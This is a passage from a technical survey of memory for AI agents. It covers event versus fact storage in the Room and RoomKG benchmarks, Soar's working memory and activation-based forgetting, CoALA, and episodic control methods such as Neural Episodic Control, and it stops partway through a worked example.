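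With this policy, each event adds one individual and each fact adds *Np*/*K*, until the agent is right about all of them. A fact is therefore worth more than an event when *Np* > *K*, at every budget and not just for the first entry. Full accuracy takes *K* + *N*(1 − *p*) entries on average, which is 48 in the 2023 Room. With 48 entries, an agent that ignored its facts when choosing events would be right only three times in four.

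Both learning agents in the 2023 Room gave the highest value to storing an unusual sighting, such as Frank's train at the circus, as an event. The agent with prefilled facts scored 116.5 with 32 entries. If we allow for the easier early questions, 16 correct facts and 16 events chosen at random would earn about 91 points, and the same facts with 16 exceptions would earn about 107. Choosing exceptions can therefore explain much of the agent's lead over the simple formula, but not the last ten points. Those points may have come from simulated rooms that happened to have more typical placements than the setting of 0.5 implies, which would also help explain the high facts-only scores.

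Outside the Room, an agent has no list of typical places to check against, but it can compare what it sees with what it expected. *Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot memory that does this. A pretrained video model turns the latest 64 frames into a list of 1,024 numbers. The system measures how far each new list is from the recent average, relative to the usual variation, and stores a short clip when this distance peaks above a threshold. It keeps about 1.7% of all frames. The rest of the robot's memory is a map of objects and places over time, which serves roughly the same purpose as facts in the Room.

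Gorlo and colleagues tested the memory with questions about seven recordings of a robot's surroundings. With the map alone, accuracy was 0.711. Adding clips from regular intervals or random moments raised it to 0.761, and the same budget of surprising clips raised it to 0.796. For questions about when something happened, the map alone was off by 1.79 minutes on average. Regular and random clips increased the error to 1.94 and 1.97 minutes, while surprising clips reduced it to 1.51. Gorlo and colleagues suggest that redundant images complicate the reasoning of the language model that answers the questions, so storing a useless event may do harm beyond taking up space.

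Other work also uses surprise to decide what to store. *Endogenous and Exogenous Memory for World Action Models* (2026) describes a robot controller with a fixed number of slots for unexpected events. The controller writes to a slot only when its prediction error is high compared with past errors, and it stores only the most surprising regions of the image. NEMORI, a memory for language agents from *What Deserves Memory* (2025), predicts what an episode will contain and then extracts whatever contradicts or adds to the prediction. But it stores the result as general knowledge rather than as an event. *Optimal forgetting*, which treats memory as a form of data compression, also predicts that the value of keeping an episode depends partly on how surprising it is.

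Exceptions also help the agent correct facts. If an agent believes that trains are usually in the kitchen, several stored events of trains at the zoo are evidence that the fact is wrong. *Episodic memory for continual model learning* (2017) studied a learner that has to decide when its simple model of the world needs to become more complex. A memory that held just one or two well-chosen observations markedly improved its performance. Keeping the most recent observations was inefficient, because the observations that together justify a change may not arrive one after another.

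An exceptions-only policy can give outdated answers when objects move. Suppose the care robot stored the sighting of Alice's pills on the windowsill at step 42, and at step 90 it sees them back in the cabinet. The new sighting is typical, so the policy discards it, and the robot keeps answering "windowsill" from the old event. To avoid this, the robot has to delete the old event whenever it sees the object back in its typical place. An empty record is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the robot saw Bob's pills in the cabinet or that it has never seen them. This makes no difference in the 2023 Room, where the questions are only about objects the agent has seen, but a robot that reminds people to take their medicine would need to distinguish the two cases.

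## The Rooms: agents that explore while they remember

In the Room, the agent receives an observation at every step, whatever it does. A care robot has to move around to find things out, and where it goes depends on what it remembers, such as which rooms it has visited and which doors were open. From 2024, Kim's group built larger worlds in which the agent walks from room to room while it answers questions. Its memory has to fit both answers and a map good enough to find more of them into the same capacity budget.

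### Two stores in the 2024 Rooms

Kim and colleagues described the first of these worlds, the Rooms, in August 2024. At each step, the agent sees the objects in its current room and what lies in each direction, and it must answer ten random questions. A run lasts 100 steps, so the maximum score is 1,000, but an agent would have to see the whole building at once to reach it.

The agent has the same three choices for each observation as in 2023, but a room shows several things at once, so the agent handles them one at a time. The strengths of facts now decay by a factor of 0.9. If this happens at every step, a fact with a strength of 3 falls to about 1 in ten steps unless the agent sees the same thing again. Without decay, an object that spent a long time in the kitchen could keep "kitchen" as its strongest location long after it had left.

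Training had two phases. In the first, the agent moved by a hand-written rule and learned only what to store. Kim and colleagues then froze its storage policy and trained it to choose where to go. Learning both at once would be harder, because the agent couldn't easily tell whether a better score came from its route or from its memory. They also trained agents with only one of the two stores, and a baseline that keeps a plain history of its observations. These are the average scores over five runs, with standard deviations:

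| Entries | Agent | Learned storage, fixed movement rule | Learned storage and movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Events only | 191 ± 42 | 194 ± 29 |
| 12 | Both stores | 105 ± 37 | 160 ± 30 |
| 12 | Facts only | 111 ± 43 | 124 ± 65 |
| 12 | Plain history | – | 144 ± 14 |
| 24 | Events only | 227 ± 21 | 209 ± 30 |
| 24 | Both stores | 127 ± 26 | 214 ± 64 |
| 24 | Facts only | 98 ± 45 | 112 ± 79 |
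| 24 | Plain history | – | 138 ± 52 |
| 48 | Events only | 201 ± 42 | 225 ± 25 |
| 48 | Both stores | 118 ± 18 | 235 ± 37 |
| 48 | Facts only | 192 ± 13 | 226 ± 97 |
| 48 | Plain history | – | 200 ± 15 |

The final scores at 48 entries are too close to rank the three agents. With five runs and a standard deviation of 97, the facts-only average is uncertain by about 43 points, so a lead of nine or ten points isn't meaningful. The events-only agent's lead at 12 entries looks more reliable, at 34 points over the agent with both stores and 70 over the facts-only agent, though these gaps are only about twice their uncertainty.

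With the fixed movement rule and 24 entries, the events-only agent scored 100 points more than the two-store agent. Learning where to go then raised the two-store agent's score by 87 points and lowered the events-only agent's by 18. The two-store agent's storage policy had not changed, so it caught up by moving better. The movement network takes the memory's contents as input, so it may have learned a route that suited what the agent tended to store.

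Events did best at small budgets here, while facts did best in the 2023 Room. A fact in the Rooms is about one object or one doorway, so each object or doorway is its own category and *Np* cannot exceed *K*. A fact can still save space by replacing repeated sightings of the same thing, which is most useful for things that don't move. At the end of one run with 24 entries, the agent held seven events and four facts about object locations, but five events and eight facts about the building's layout.

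More memory did not always help. The plain-history agent's score fell from 200 with 48 memory entries to 155 with 96 and 144 with 192. Kim and colleagues suggest that longer histories contain more irrelevant observations. The last two scores are rough, however, with standard deviations of 77 and 68.

In February 2026 the researchers replaced this paper with one about a new environment and a new kind of memory, and asked that citations of the old version count as references to the new one. The 2024 scores are better treated as early evidence than as a settled result.

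### RoomKG and its single labelled store

The new environment is now called RoomKG. *A Neurosymbolic Benchmark for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory in Partially Observable Environments* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026) later described it more fully and corrected the scores. RoomKG has 49 rooms in a seven-by-seven grid, 18 fixed objects such as a desk, and 18 moving ones with names such as Sarah. Between the rooms, 36 inner walls open and close in cycles of two to ten steps. Each moving object has its own list of preferred directions and takes the first one that is open, so nothing moves at random.

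At each step the agent sees five or six facts: one for each of the four directions, one for its own position, and one for any object in the room. It answers one question, such as "Where is Sarah?", and earns a point if it is right. The objects move, then the agent, then the walls. A run has 100 questions.

A single long-term store replaces the separate stores for events and facts. Each entry records when it was added, when it was last used and how many times it has been recalled, and the eviction rules use these three labels. If the agent sees Sarah in the living room at step 4 and in the kitchen at step 10, it keeps both entries. It also adds a new entry each time it sees the same thing again. It resolves contradictions only when a question arrives, by choosing the newest, most recently used or most often used entry. If Sarah is in the room with the agent, the agent answers from what it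 sees.

Each entry now has labels for recency and frequency, which previously determined the choice between two stores. An agent that answers from the newest entry treats its memory as a record of events, while one that answers from the most frequently used entry relies on something closer to established knowledge. The designer no longer has to fix how much space each kind of memory gets, which was a problem for the learning agents in the Room.

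But the agent can no longer save space with a general fact like "laptops are on desks", because no entry in RoomKG covers more than one object. The recall count is also a poor substitute for the old strength, because it rises whenever the agent uses an entry, whether or not the answer was right. For example, each time the agent wrongly answers with Sarah's old location, that entry's count rises and the entry looks more useful.

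### Scores from 0 to 512 entries

There are three rules for answering, three for deciding which map entries to trust, and three for eviction, which makes 27 combinations. Kim and colleagues tested them all, and chose the combination to report at each capacity by its score in training. The range of test scores shows how much the choice matters:

| Entries | Worst combination | Median | Best combination |
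|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 15.5 |
| 128 | 23.8 | 30.6 | 33.2 |
| 512 | 45.3 | 45.7 | 46.5 |

With 16 memory entries or fewer, neural networks that read a history of the same observations did better than these agents. From 32 entries upward, the agents' labelled memory did better in the test. Its lead at 32 was narrow and depended on choosing good rules, since the best network reached 14.2 and the median combination of rules only 9.7.

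At 512 entries the labelled memory scored 45.6, more than three times the best network's 14.2. The February paper had reported 46.5 against 11.2, roughly a fourfold lead. Its 46.5 matches the highest test score among the 27 combinations, and choosing a combination by its test score gives the labelled memory an unfair advantage. The revised comparison removes that advantage and takes the best network score from eight versions and all capacities.

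The eviction rule matters most when space is short. Removing the least often used entry was the selected rule at eight of the ten capacities tested, although it tied with other rules at two of them. Most entries are never recalled, so the rule breaks ties between entries by removing the one that has gone unused longest, and in practice it combines frequency with recency.

Kim and colleagues also tested a store of plain facts without labels. Seeing the same thing again adds nothing to this store, so it holds about 300 entries after a full run. The labelled store fills up with repeated sightings, yet it scored higher at every capacity from 32 upward, with 45.6 against 42.1 for the plain store at a capacity of 512.

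This is RoomKG's closest comparison between events and facts without times. Events do better despite taking more space, probably because the plain agent has to pick at random when it has seen Sarah in two places. The plain agent also evicts at random when full and uses a slightly different search procedure, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. The gap is small partly because half of the objects, such as desks, never move, so knowing when they were seen doesn't help locate them.

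Even the best agents get fewer than half the questions right. A larger store wouldn't help, since a run produces only 500 to 600 observed facts, and doubling the capacity to 1,024 entries left the selected agent's score unchanged. The agent takes about 70 steps to visit every room. At the end of one run, its memory had entries for 16 of the 18 fixed objects but only 6 of the 18 moving ones. If questions were spread evenly over the 36 objects, it could have answered at most 61% of them at that point, even with every entry up to date.

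Kim and colleagues call the remaining gap the irreducible cost of partial observability. An agent could probably reduce some of it, since a better route might let it see more of the moving objects. The objects also follow fixed rules, so an agent that worked out those rules could predict where Sarah had gone instead of answering with the last place it saw her.

### Why the neural agents had a harder task

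The neural agents used either an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state, or a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The agents had only about 11,600 to 68,100 parameters. Kim and colleagues left out agents built on large language models because their scores would mix the effect of memory with the effects of pretraining and prompting.

The agents with labelled memory follow written procedures. They answer by looking up matching entries, and they explore by searching the remembered map outward from the current room until they find the least-visited one. The neural agents have to learn both skills together from the same reward. At each step they choose one of 49 rooms as the answer and one of five moves, which gives 245 combinations. A wrong answer earns no reward, even if the move was good, and a good move may lead to reward only many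 steps later.

A larger memory made learning even harder, because the networks had longer histories to process but the same 200 training runs. The networks also stopped finding new rooms early, the LSTM around step 30 and the Transformer around step 50, and no memory could include the contents of rooms they never entered.

A reviewer for the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence called the comparison "substantially confounded" for these reasons. The reviewer also objected that the networks had no equivalent of the time labels, and asked for a version that did. Kim and colleagues then trained networks with an explicit arrival time on every observation. On average, this raised the score by about one point in training and lowered it by less than one point in the test. In the letter with their revision, Kim and colleagues wrote that the reviewers had found real errors. They said they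 had rechecked every comparison in the results and corrected those that didn't hold.

The extra test makes it unlikely that the networks failed for lack of time information, but they still lacked the hand-written search. A fairer comparison would send both kinds of agent along the same route and score only their answers. The threefold gap measures the effect of the whole design, including the search as well as the memory.

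Kim and colleagues attribute the networks' lead at the smallest capacities to guesses that training had rewarded. The training and test buildings are the same, so a network can learn over 200 runs that the desk is in the gym. In effect, the network stores this general fact in its parameters, outside the capacity budget.

### Learning what to keep

Storing every observation wastes much of a memory that holds only 128 entries. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues trained an agent to decide whether to store each new fact in long-term memory. They left the rules for answering, exploring and evicting unchanged, so any improvement had to come from this decision.

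The method is a form of the Q-learning used in the Room, with one value for keeping each observed fact and one for dropping it. The number of facts varies from step to step, which causes a problem when the method looks ahead to the value of the next situation. If there are six facts now and five at the next step, it pairs five of the current facts with the next five at random and updates only those. The paired facts may have nothing to do with each other, and Kim and colleagues describe the method as practical rather than theoretically complete. It worked well enough to beat every fixed rule they tried:

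| What the agent stores | Test score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| What the network chooses to keep | 38.9 ± 3.1 |
| Only facts that are not already in memory | 32.0 ± 1.3 |
| Everything | 29.7 ± 2.3 |
| Each fact with a 50% chance | 22.4 ± 3.6 |

The learned policy also beat the best of the 27 rule combinations at this capacity, which scored 33.2 and was selected after the results were known. The policy closed about half the gap between the best fixed storage rule at 128 entries and the labelled memory at 512. Choosing what to store helped an agent with limited space roughly as much as a large increase in capacity.

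Its choices over one test run show how it did this:

| Kind of fact | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own position | 98 | 2 |
| An object's location | 58 | 2 |
| What lies in one direction from a room | 68 | 332 |

At step 26, for example, the agent was in the studio, where there was a table. It kept the table's location and its own, and dropped all four links to the surroundings. Its own position is worth keeping, even though no question is about it, because knowing which rooms it has visited helps it explore. Most map links are less useful because walls keep opening and closing, so an old link may be wrong.

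Dropping links also lets other entries stay in memory longer. An agent that stores all 560 facts adds 5.6 entries per step, so with oldest-first eviction, 128 entries would cover about 23 steps. The learned policy kept 224 facts, and at that rate the same space would cover about 57 steps. The agent actually evicts the least recently used entry, but the effect should be similar. Sarah's last known location is then much more likely to be in memory when the agent is asked about her.

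The objects in the table all appear in the test questions, and the three rows together cover every fact the agent saw, so the agent never met an object that nobody asked about. The 58 out of 60 therefore shows that the policy keeps object locations, but not that it can tell which objects will matter. A simple rule that kept all locations and about one map link in six would make nearly the same choices, but Kim and colleagues didn't test such a rule. Part of the seven-point gain may come from comparing the policy with weak fixed rules, none of which treated locations and map links differently.

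The training and test runs use the same rooms, wall cycles and object movements, and differ only in the order of the questions. The policy scored similarly in both, 37.2 in training and 38.9 in the test, which shows that it hadn't memorised a sequence of questions. It could still depend on this particular building, for instance if it learned which links are useful there, and only a test in a different building could show whether it does.

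Giving the network more information lowered its score. The best version used only the facts in the current room, and one that also used the long-term store scored 35.1. This is surprising, since the value of storing something in the Room depended heavily on what was already there. The full store may have been too much for a small network to learn from in 200 runs. Two other designs that accounted for the type of relation scored below 14, worse than keeping facts at random. So the advantage of learned storage depends heavily on the network used.

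### Learning which rule to apply

The agent can also learn how to use the labels. In July 2026, Kim and colleagues trained a network to choose among the existing rules at each step. In full, their "where is Sarah?" example has a memory with room for only three entries. At step 12 it holds:

| Entry | Added at step | Last used at step | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah is in the living room | 4 | 11 | 5 |
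| Sarah is in the kitchen | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| The floor lamp is in the attic | 2 | 9 | 3 |

If Sarah has moved to the kitchen, only the newest-entry rule gives the right answer.

If a new observation arrives and the agent has to make room, the oldest-first and least-recently-used rules both remove the floor lamp entry. The least-frequently-used rule removes Sarah's kitchen entry, after which all three answering rules return "living room". A good answering rule can't make up for a bad eviction, so the agent has to coordinate eviction with answering.

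The network takes the current observation and the labelled store as input, and estimates how useful each rule would be for answering, exploring and evicting. It learns the estimates for answering from whether the current answer is right. Exploration and eviction affect what the agent will remember later, so their estimates also include future rewards. During one test run, the network's preferred answering rule shifted from the most recently used entry to the newest entry. Kim and colleagues think this is because reused facts are still current early in a run, while later the latest sighting more often answers the question.

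They tested this only with 512 entries, where the gain was small. The best learned version scored 47.3, with a standard deviation of 1.0 over five runs. The fixed rules scored 45.6, and a control called "random meta", which chooses among the rules at random, scored 46.3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. With only five runs, the one-point lead over random choice could be due to chance.

The capacity probably explains this better than any fault in the method. With room for 512 of the 500 to 600 facts in a run, the agent rarely has to evict anything, and the 27 fixed combinations were within 1.3 points of each other. The gap between the best and worst combinations was almost 8 points at 32 entries and more than 9 at 128, so an agent that could pick the right rule at each step would have much more to gain at those capacities.

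## Soar: a small working memory backed by long-term stores

When an agent in RoomKG evicts an entry, it loses that information unless it sees the same thing again. An agent built on Soar can remove something from working memory and still have a copy in a long-term store. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes on which developers build different agents. Researchers have worked on it since the early 1980s and have used it to control robots and computer-game characters.

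Soar's tightest limit is on decision time. Its developers want every decision to take less than 50 milliseconds so that the agent can react to its surroundings, but decisions slow down as working memory grows. Soar doesn't make its memories share a fixed number of entries.

### One decision

Working memory holds what the agent sees, its goals, the results of its reasoning and anything it has just retrieved. It is a graph made of small elements, such as (cup, colour, blue). The agent's skills are if-then rules in procedural memory, which respond to whatever is in working memory. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, divides each decision into five phases. For a care robot fetching Alice's cup, they would work like this:

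1. **Input.** Soar adds the latest sensor readings to working memory, along with the results of any retrieval the robot has requested.
2. **Elaboration.** Every rule whose conditions match fires, many of them in parallel. One might conclude that the cup is close enough to pick up because it is less than eight inches away. Others propose actions or state which proposal is better.
3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure compares the proposals and chooses one.
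4. **Application.** More rules carry out the chosen action. They can change working memory, write a command for the gripper, or write a query for a long-term store.
5. **Output.** Soar sends the command or query to its destination.

Soar removes some items from working memory automatically. If a rule proposes moving forward because the path is clear, the proposal disappears when someone steps in the way. But changes made in the application phase stay after their rules stop matching, so if a robot keeps adding rooms to its map, the rooms accumulate in working memory.

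### Asking the long-term stores

A query is a cue, a partial description of what the agent wants. A cue for semantic memory describes one concept, such as a room with a bin in it, and Soar returns everything stored about the best match. A cue for episodic memory describes part of a whole situation. Soar returns the episode that matches best, favouring recent ones, and the agent can then step forward to see what happened next.

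Laird gives an example that needs both stores. To say when you last saw your mother's sister, you first need to know who she is, which is a general fact. You can then search for the latest event that includes her.

Soar automatically records a snapshot of working memory as an episode after every decision, and saves space by storing only what has changed. The agent has to issue a command to save anything to semantic memory while it runs. According to Soar's *Semantic Memory* manual page, each command saves only one level of the graph, so a detailed map takes several commands. If Alice moves her pills from the windowsill to the bathroom, the robot can update the fact in semantic memory, but the old episodes will still show the windowsill. The robot can therefore answer both "Where does Alice keep her pills?" and "Where did she keep them last month?"

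Soar's episodic memory keeps growing, and old episodes gradually take longer to find, while retrieval time for recent ones stays constant. Derbinsky (2012), in *A Multi-Domain Evaluation of Scaling in a General Episodic Memory*, tested whether Soar could support hours to days of real-time operation in games, robotics, planning and language tasks. Search time depended on the environment, the task and the cue, as well as the number of stored episodes.

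### Why working memory has to stay small

Soar keeps some facts outside working memory, even though rules then need a query to use them. Laird's reason is that matching rules against working memory takes much more computation as it grows. For example, a rule that looks for two rooms joined by a door has 90 ordered pairs to consider when working memory holds ten rooms, and 9,900 when it holds a hundred. Soar avoids much of this work by processing only what has changed, but each change still has more elements to combine with in a larger memory.

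A retrieval, by contrast, takes time only when the agent needs one. Suppose that keeping a room in working memory adds 0.1 milliseconds to every decision, and that fetching it from semantic memory takes 20 milliseconds. Dropping the room saves time if the robot won't need it for more than 200 decisions. The robot can't know this in advance, so it has to estimate how soon it will use each element again.

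### Base-level activation

Soar makes this estimate from how recently and how often the agent has used an element. The formula, which came from psychological research on human memory, is

*B* = ln(Σ *t*⁻ᵈ)

Here *t* is the number of decisions since one past use, the sum covers all past uses, and *d* sets how fast their effect fades. In Soar's *wm* documentation, the default value of *d* is 0.5 and the threshold for forgetting is −2. With *d* = 0.5, each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age:

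| Part of the map | Decisions since each use | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's room | 4, 25, 100 | 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.80 | −0.22 |
| Bob's room | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 4 × 0.10 = 0.40 | −0.92 |
| Lounge | 9 | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| Laundry | 64 | 0.125 | −2.08 |

Only the laundry falls below the threshold. A least-recently-used rule would have dropped Bob's room first, even though the robot used it four times in one decision.

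The activation of an element used once falls below the threshold of −2 after *e*⁴, or about 55, decisions, which take less than three seconds at 50 milliseconds each. Two uses at the same moment keep the element above the threshold four times as long, and in general the time grows with the square of the number of uses. In an example from the documentation, the agent used an element six times in each of the last ten decisions. The element's activation is 3.4, and without further use it would stay above the threshold for about 196,500 decisions, or up to 2.7 hours.

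The settings therefore control the size of working memory only indirectly. If a robot adds two map elements per decision and uses each one once, about 110 of them will be in memory at any time. Lowering *d* to 0.4 raises this to about 300, and raising it to 0.6 lowers it to about 56. The threshold alone can't enforce a strict limit, because working memory still grows when the robot adds elements faster.

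Soar also uses base-level activation to choose between matches in semantic memory. If an agent looks up "bank" after using the financial meaning, that meaning has higher activation. Related concepts in working memory also influence the choice, so an agent canoeing down a river is more likely to retrieve the riverbank meaning.

### Forgetting what can be restored

Low activation shows only that the agent probably won't need an element soon. Alice's penicillin allergy, which nobody has asked about since she moved in, would also have low activation. Derbinsky and Laird (2013), in *Effective and efficient forgetting of learned knowledge*, therefore add a second condition: the agent must be able to reconstruct what it drops. Soar removes a low-activation element from working memory only if semantic memory can restore it. If the allergy is in semantic memory, the robot can drop it from working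 memory and look it up before giving Alice a pill. If the allergy is stored only in working memory, the robot keeps it there.

Forgetting from working memory is off by default in Soar. When it is on, Soar removes any element with low activation, unless the designer uses an optional safeguard that limits removal to elements linked to semantic memory. This safeguard checks only that the link exists, not that the two copies agree. A robot that changes its map after storing it should therefore store it again, or it may later restore the old version.

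Derbinsky and Laird tested the policy on a mobile robot exploring the third floor of the computer science building at the University of Michigan. The robot built a map as it went and used it to plan routes. They compared three versions over 3,600 seconds:

- With no forgetting, the map kept growing in working memory, and decision times passed the 50-millisecond limit within the hour.
- With clean-up rules written for this task, decision times stayed under the limit, but such rules are hard to get right.
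- With activation-based forgetting and a suitable decay setting, decisions were faster than with the clean-up rules.

By the time the robot reached one end of the floor, it had dropped the rooms at the other end from working memory, but it could still retrieve them if a route required them. As the calculation above suggests, this result depends on the decay setting, so the general policy still needed some tuning.

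Recalculating every element's activation at every decision would use up the time that forgetting saves by keeping memory small. Soar instead estimates the earliest decision at which an element could fall below the threshold and checks it then. For the heavily used element in the documentation, the first check comes after about 19,600 decisions, well before the element can be dropped. Computing the estimate was 15 to 20 times faster than calculating exactly when an element would fall below the threshold.

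Derbinsky and Laird also applied the idea to procedural memory, with an agent that learned liar's dice, a game of bidding on hidden dice. The agent stored an estimated value for each action in each situation, and after 40,000 games these estimates took up about 2 gigabytes. An earlier method of forgetting had cut this to 400–500 megabytes, but the agent played worse. The new policy dropped estimates that the agent rarely used and could probably learn again. With this policy, the agent used more memory than with the earlier method but less than 2 gigabytes, and it won about as often as it did without forgetting.

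In both tests, forgetting worked because the agent could replace what it lost. The robot could retrieve it from a larger store, and the dice player could relearn it by playing more games. Neither test shows how to divide a fixed memory budget between events and facts, since the robot's semantic memory didn't compete with its working memory for space.

### Learning when to ask

Another drawback of dropping an element is that rules respond only to what is in working memory, so a fact in long-term memory can't influence the agent until a rule queries it. If the robot has dropped the fact that the lift is out of order, it may plan a route through the lift unless a rule prompts it to check long-term memory first.

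In *Learning to use episodic memory*, Gorski and Laird (2011) studied whether an agent can learn when to make such queries. Their simulated world has two wells and a shelter. Only one well has water at a time, and drinking from it moves the water to the other. The agent becomes thirsty about every ten steps and sees only its current location, so it has to remember where it last drank. It gains 8 points for quenching its thirst and loses 1 point for each action in the world, but only 0.1 for each memory action.

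Soar recorded every episode, so the agent had to learn only how to retrieve and how to act. It learned both by Q-learning, as in the Room, and started without knowing what "empty" or "water" meant. Each result is an average over 250 trials.

In the first experiment, the agent learned to wait until it was thirsty, use "resource: water" as its cue, and go to the well it had not drunk from last. Five useless cues slowed its learning but didn't prevent it. Without episodic memory, the agent could not tell which well to visit, and its reward stayed low. In a harder version with a third well that was always empty, the agent with episodic memory also learned to combine two features into one cue.

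Another experiment required the agent to recall the last time it was in the same situation and then step forward through its memories to see what it did next. It learned the best behaviour in only 71% of trials, because a memory was useful only if the agent had behaved sensibly at the time. If it had wandered at random the last time it was thirsty, recalling that episode gave it no information about the wells. In the other trials, it learned a cruder method. It always tried the same well first, and if that was empty, it made a retrieval, returned to the shelter and went to the other well. It ignored what it had retrieved and used only the fact that it had made a retrieval.

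That method needs just one bit, so Gorski and Laird replaced episodic memory with a single value that the agent could set to true or false. When they gave the agent fixed rules for setting it, the agent reached the best behaviour within 500 actions. When the agent had to learn even half of those rules itself, it failed, although one bit was enough capacity for the task.

Gorski and Laird's explanation is that an agent with a wrong value has no other information to correct it with. An agent with a full record can try another query if the first is useless. This is an argument for storing more than a task requires, at least while the agent is learning. It may apply less to language agents, which already know, for example, that an empty well has no water.

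### From Soar to language agents

The framework known as CoALA, which Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, proposed, carries Soar's division over to agents built on language models:

| Memory | In Soar | In CoALA |
|---|---|---|
| Working | A graph of perceptions, goals and retrieved knowledge | Data that persists between model calls, part of which goes into each prompt |
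| Semantic | Facts the agent deliberately stores or a designer loads | Facts from an external source or from the model's own reasoning |
| Episodic | A snapshot after every decision | Past events, runs of a task or examples |
| Procedural | If-then rules | The model's parameters and the agent's code |

The language model performs many of the functions that hand-written rules perform in Soar. For example, the agent Reflexion reviews a failed attempt, concludes that "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", and stores this as a fact for later attempts. This division of memory is still in use, and *Procedural Graphs* (2026) builds on it to give procedural memory a more explicit structure.

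CoALA describes what each memory contains but sets no size limit or eviction rule. Sumers and colleagues note that research on language agents has mostly focused on adding to memory, and they call modifying and deleting "understudied". It is also unclear whether a budget would apply to the prompt, the working memory it draws on or the long-term stores.

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises CoALA for not giving semantic and episodic memory different rules for updating or decay. It argues that new evidence should replace an old fact, whereas a record of yesterday's conversation should fade unless the agent turns it into something lasting. Soar makes a different distinction between the two, in which agents can revise facts but episodes stay unchanged. Ding and colleagues also criticise language agents for using the older vocabulary without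 the mechanisms that kept the memories separate.

Derbinsky and Laird's second condition would be easy to add to a language agent. The agent could drop a long document from its prompt if it had saved the file and kept the file's name, but it would keep a user's spoken instruction that was stored nowhere else. CoALA leaves that choice to the designer.

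## Neural episodic control: remembering single outcomes to learn faster

Gorski and Laird's thirsty agent recalled an event and then worked out which well to visit. In episodic control, an agent uses its past more directly, by repeating whatever led to the best result. The main advantage is faster learning, because the agent can benefit from a success it has seen only once. Its memory is the table of returns that reinforcement learning researchers call "episodic".

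### Why repeat one success instead of planning

In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007), Lengyel and Dayan asked why anyone should act on a single memory when they could use statistics from many events. In their account, semantic memory holds these statistics, which an agent can use to predict where each action leads and plan ahead. But planning means searching a tree of actions and consequences while holding partial results in working memory. A real agent has to cut the search short, which adds errors to its estimate of each action's value.

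These errors matter most when an agent has few observations. It then has little reason to think one action is much better than another, so its estimates are close together. Suppose the shortened search adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to each estimate. If the estimates for two actions are 1 and 1.5, the agent picks the worse one 43% of the time. If more experience moves the estimates to 1 and 6, it picks the worse one only 4% of the time.

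An episodic controller avoids the search. When it receives a larger reward than it expected, it stores the sequence of states and actions that led there. If it meets one of those states again, it follows the stored sequence, or the one with the highest reward if several apply.

Lengyel and Dayan tested this on small decision trees. Each state offered four actions, and each action led to one of two, three or four next states, with randomly drawn probabilities. After two steps the agent reached an end state and received a reward. Average rewards varied across end states with a standard deviation of 5, and individual rewards varied around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. The comparison included a perfect planner, a planner with added errors and an episodic controller.

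The episodic controller beat the error-prone planner at first, but the planner later overtook it because extra experience barely improved the episodic controller. The episodic controller's lead lasted longer when each action had more possible outcomes. Lengyel and Dayan set the size of the planner's errors by hand, so their simulations show that the planner can overtake the episodic controller, but not how soon to expect it.

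The episodic controller stops improving because it relies on single outcomes, which may have been lucky. Suppose the care robot can take a shortcut through a garden door that is unlocked one time in ten. The shortcut earns 10 points when the door is unlocked and none when it is locked, an average of 1, while the main corridor always earns 5. Once the robot has found the door unlocked, its best result for the shortcut is 10, so it keeps going back. A robot that averaged its results would soon choose the corridor.

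Brea (2017), in *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?*, objects that planning need not take so much computation. His alternative, prioritised sweeping, works backwards. When the agent's estimate of a state's value changes, it updates the values of the states that lead there, starting with the largest changes. When it has to act, it only needs to look up a value, as an episodic controller does.

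Brea shows that episodic control and prioritised sweeping are equivalent in trees where every action has a fixed result. In a maze, where routes meet, prioritised sweeping can combine parts of different routes into one the agent has never taken. Even a version that deleted its model after every run, to match the memory and computation of episodic control, was nearly optimal in the maze. Episodic control soon fell behind ordinary Q-learning with a bonus for exploring.

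The full method can need much more memory, however. With 1,000 states and four actions, an episodic table has at most 4,000 entries, while a complete model of where each action might lead could need four million. If each action in each state has only one possible result, the model also needs only 4,000. The episodic table therefore saves the most memory in unpredictable environments, but a single outcome is also least reliable as a guide there.

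### How Neural Episodic Control works

*Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to video games. The agent stored the highest return for each state and action, and for an unfamiliar state it took an unweighted average of the returns from the most similar stored states. Between 10% and 60% of the states in five Atari games matched an earlier one exactly. In three-dimensional mazes fewer than 0.1% did, yet the agent still learned quickly. In a level where it had to collect apples and avoid lemons, it needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a score that took a standard method over 40 million.

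That agent had no way to learn which differences between states matter. Two Pong screens may look almost identical although the ball, which is only a few pixels, is in a different place. Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, added a neural network that learns this from rewards. Their agent, NEC, works as follows:

1. **Make a key.** The network turns the current screen into a list of numbers, the key *h*.
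2. **Find similar states.** The agent has one dictionary for each action, and every entry pairs an earlier key with an estimated return. In each dictionary, the agent finds the 50 keys closest to *h*.
3. **Estimate the return.** The agent averages the 50 stored returns, giving closer keys more weight.
4. **Act.** It takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random choice.
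5. **Write the result.** After 100 more steps, the agent adds up the rewards it received, with later ones discounted, and adds its current estimate for the state it has reached. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate counts for about 37% of its value. The agent stores the total under the old key. If the same key is already there, it moves the stored value towards the new one.
6. **Evict.** Each dictionary holds up to 500,000 entries. When one is full, the agent overwrites the entry that has gone longest without appearing among the nearest neighbours.

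The weights in step 3 come from a formula called a kernel:

*k*(*h*, *hᵢ*) = 1 / (‖*h* − *hᵢ*‖² + 0.001)

Here ‖*h* − *hᵢ*‖ is the distance between the current key and a stored one. The agent divides each result by the sum of the results for all the neighbours, so the weights add up to 1. The small constant prevents division by zero when two keys are identical.

Suppose the care robot is at the lift and looks up "turn left", using three neighbours instead of 50:

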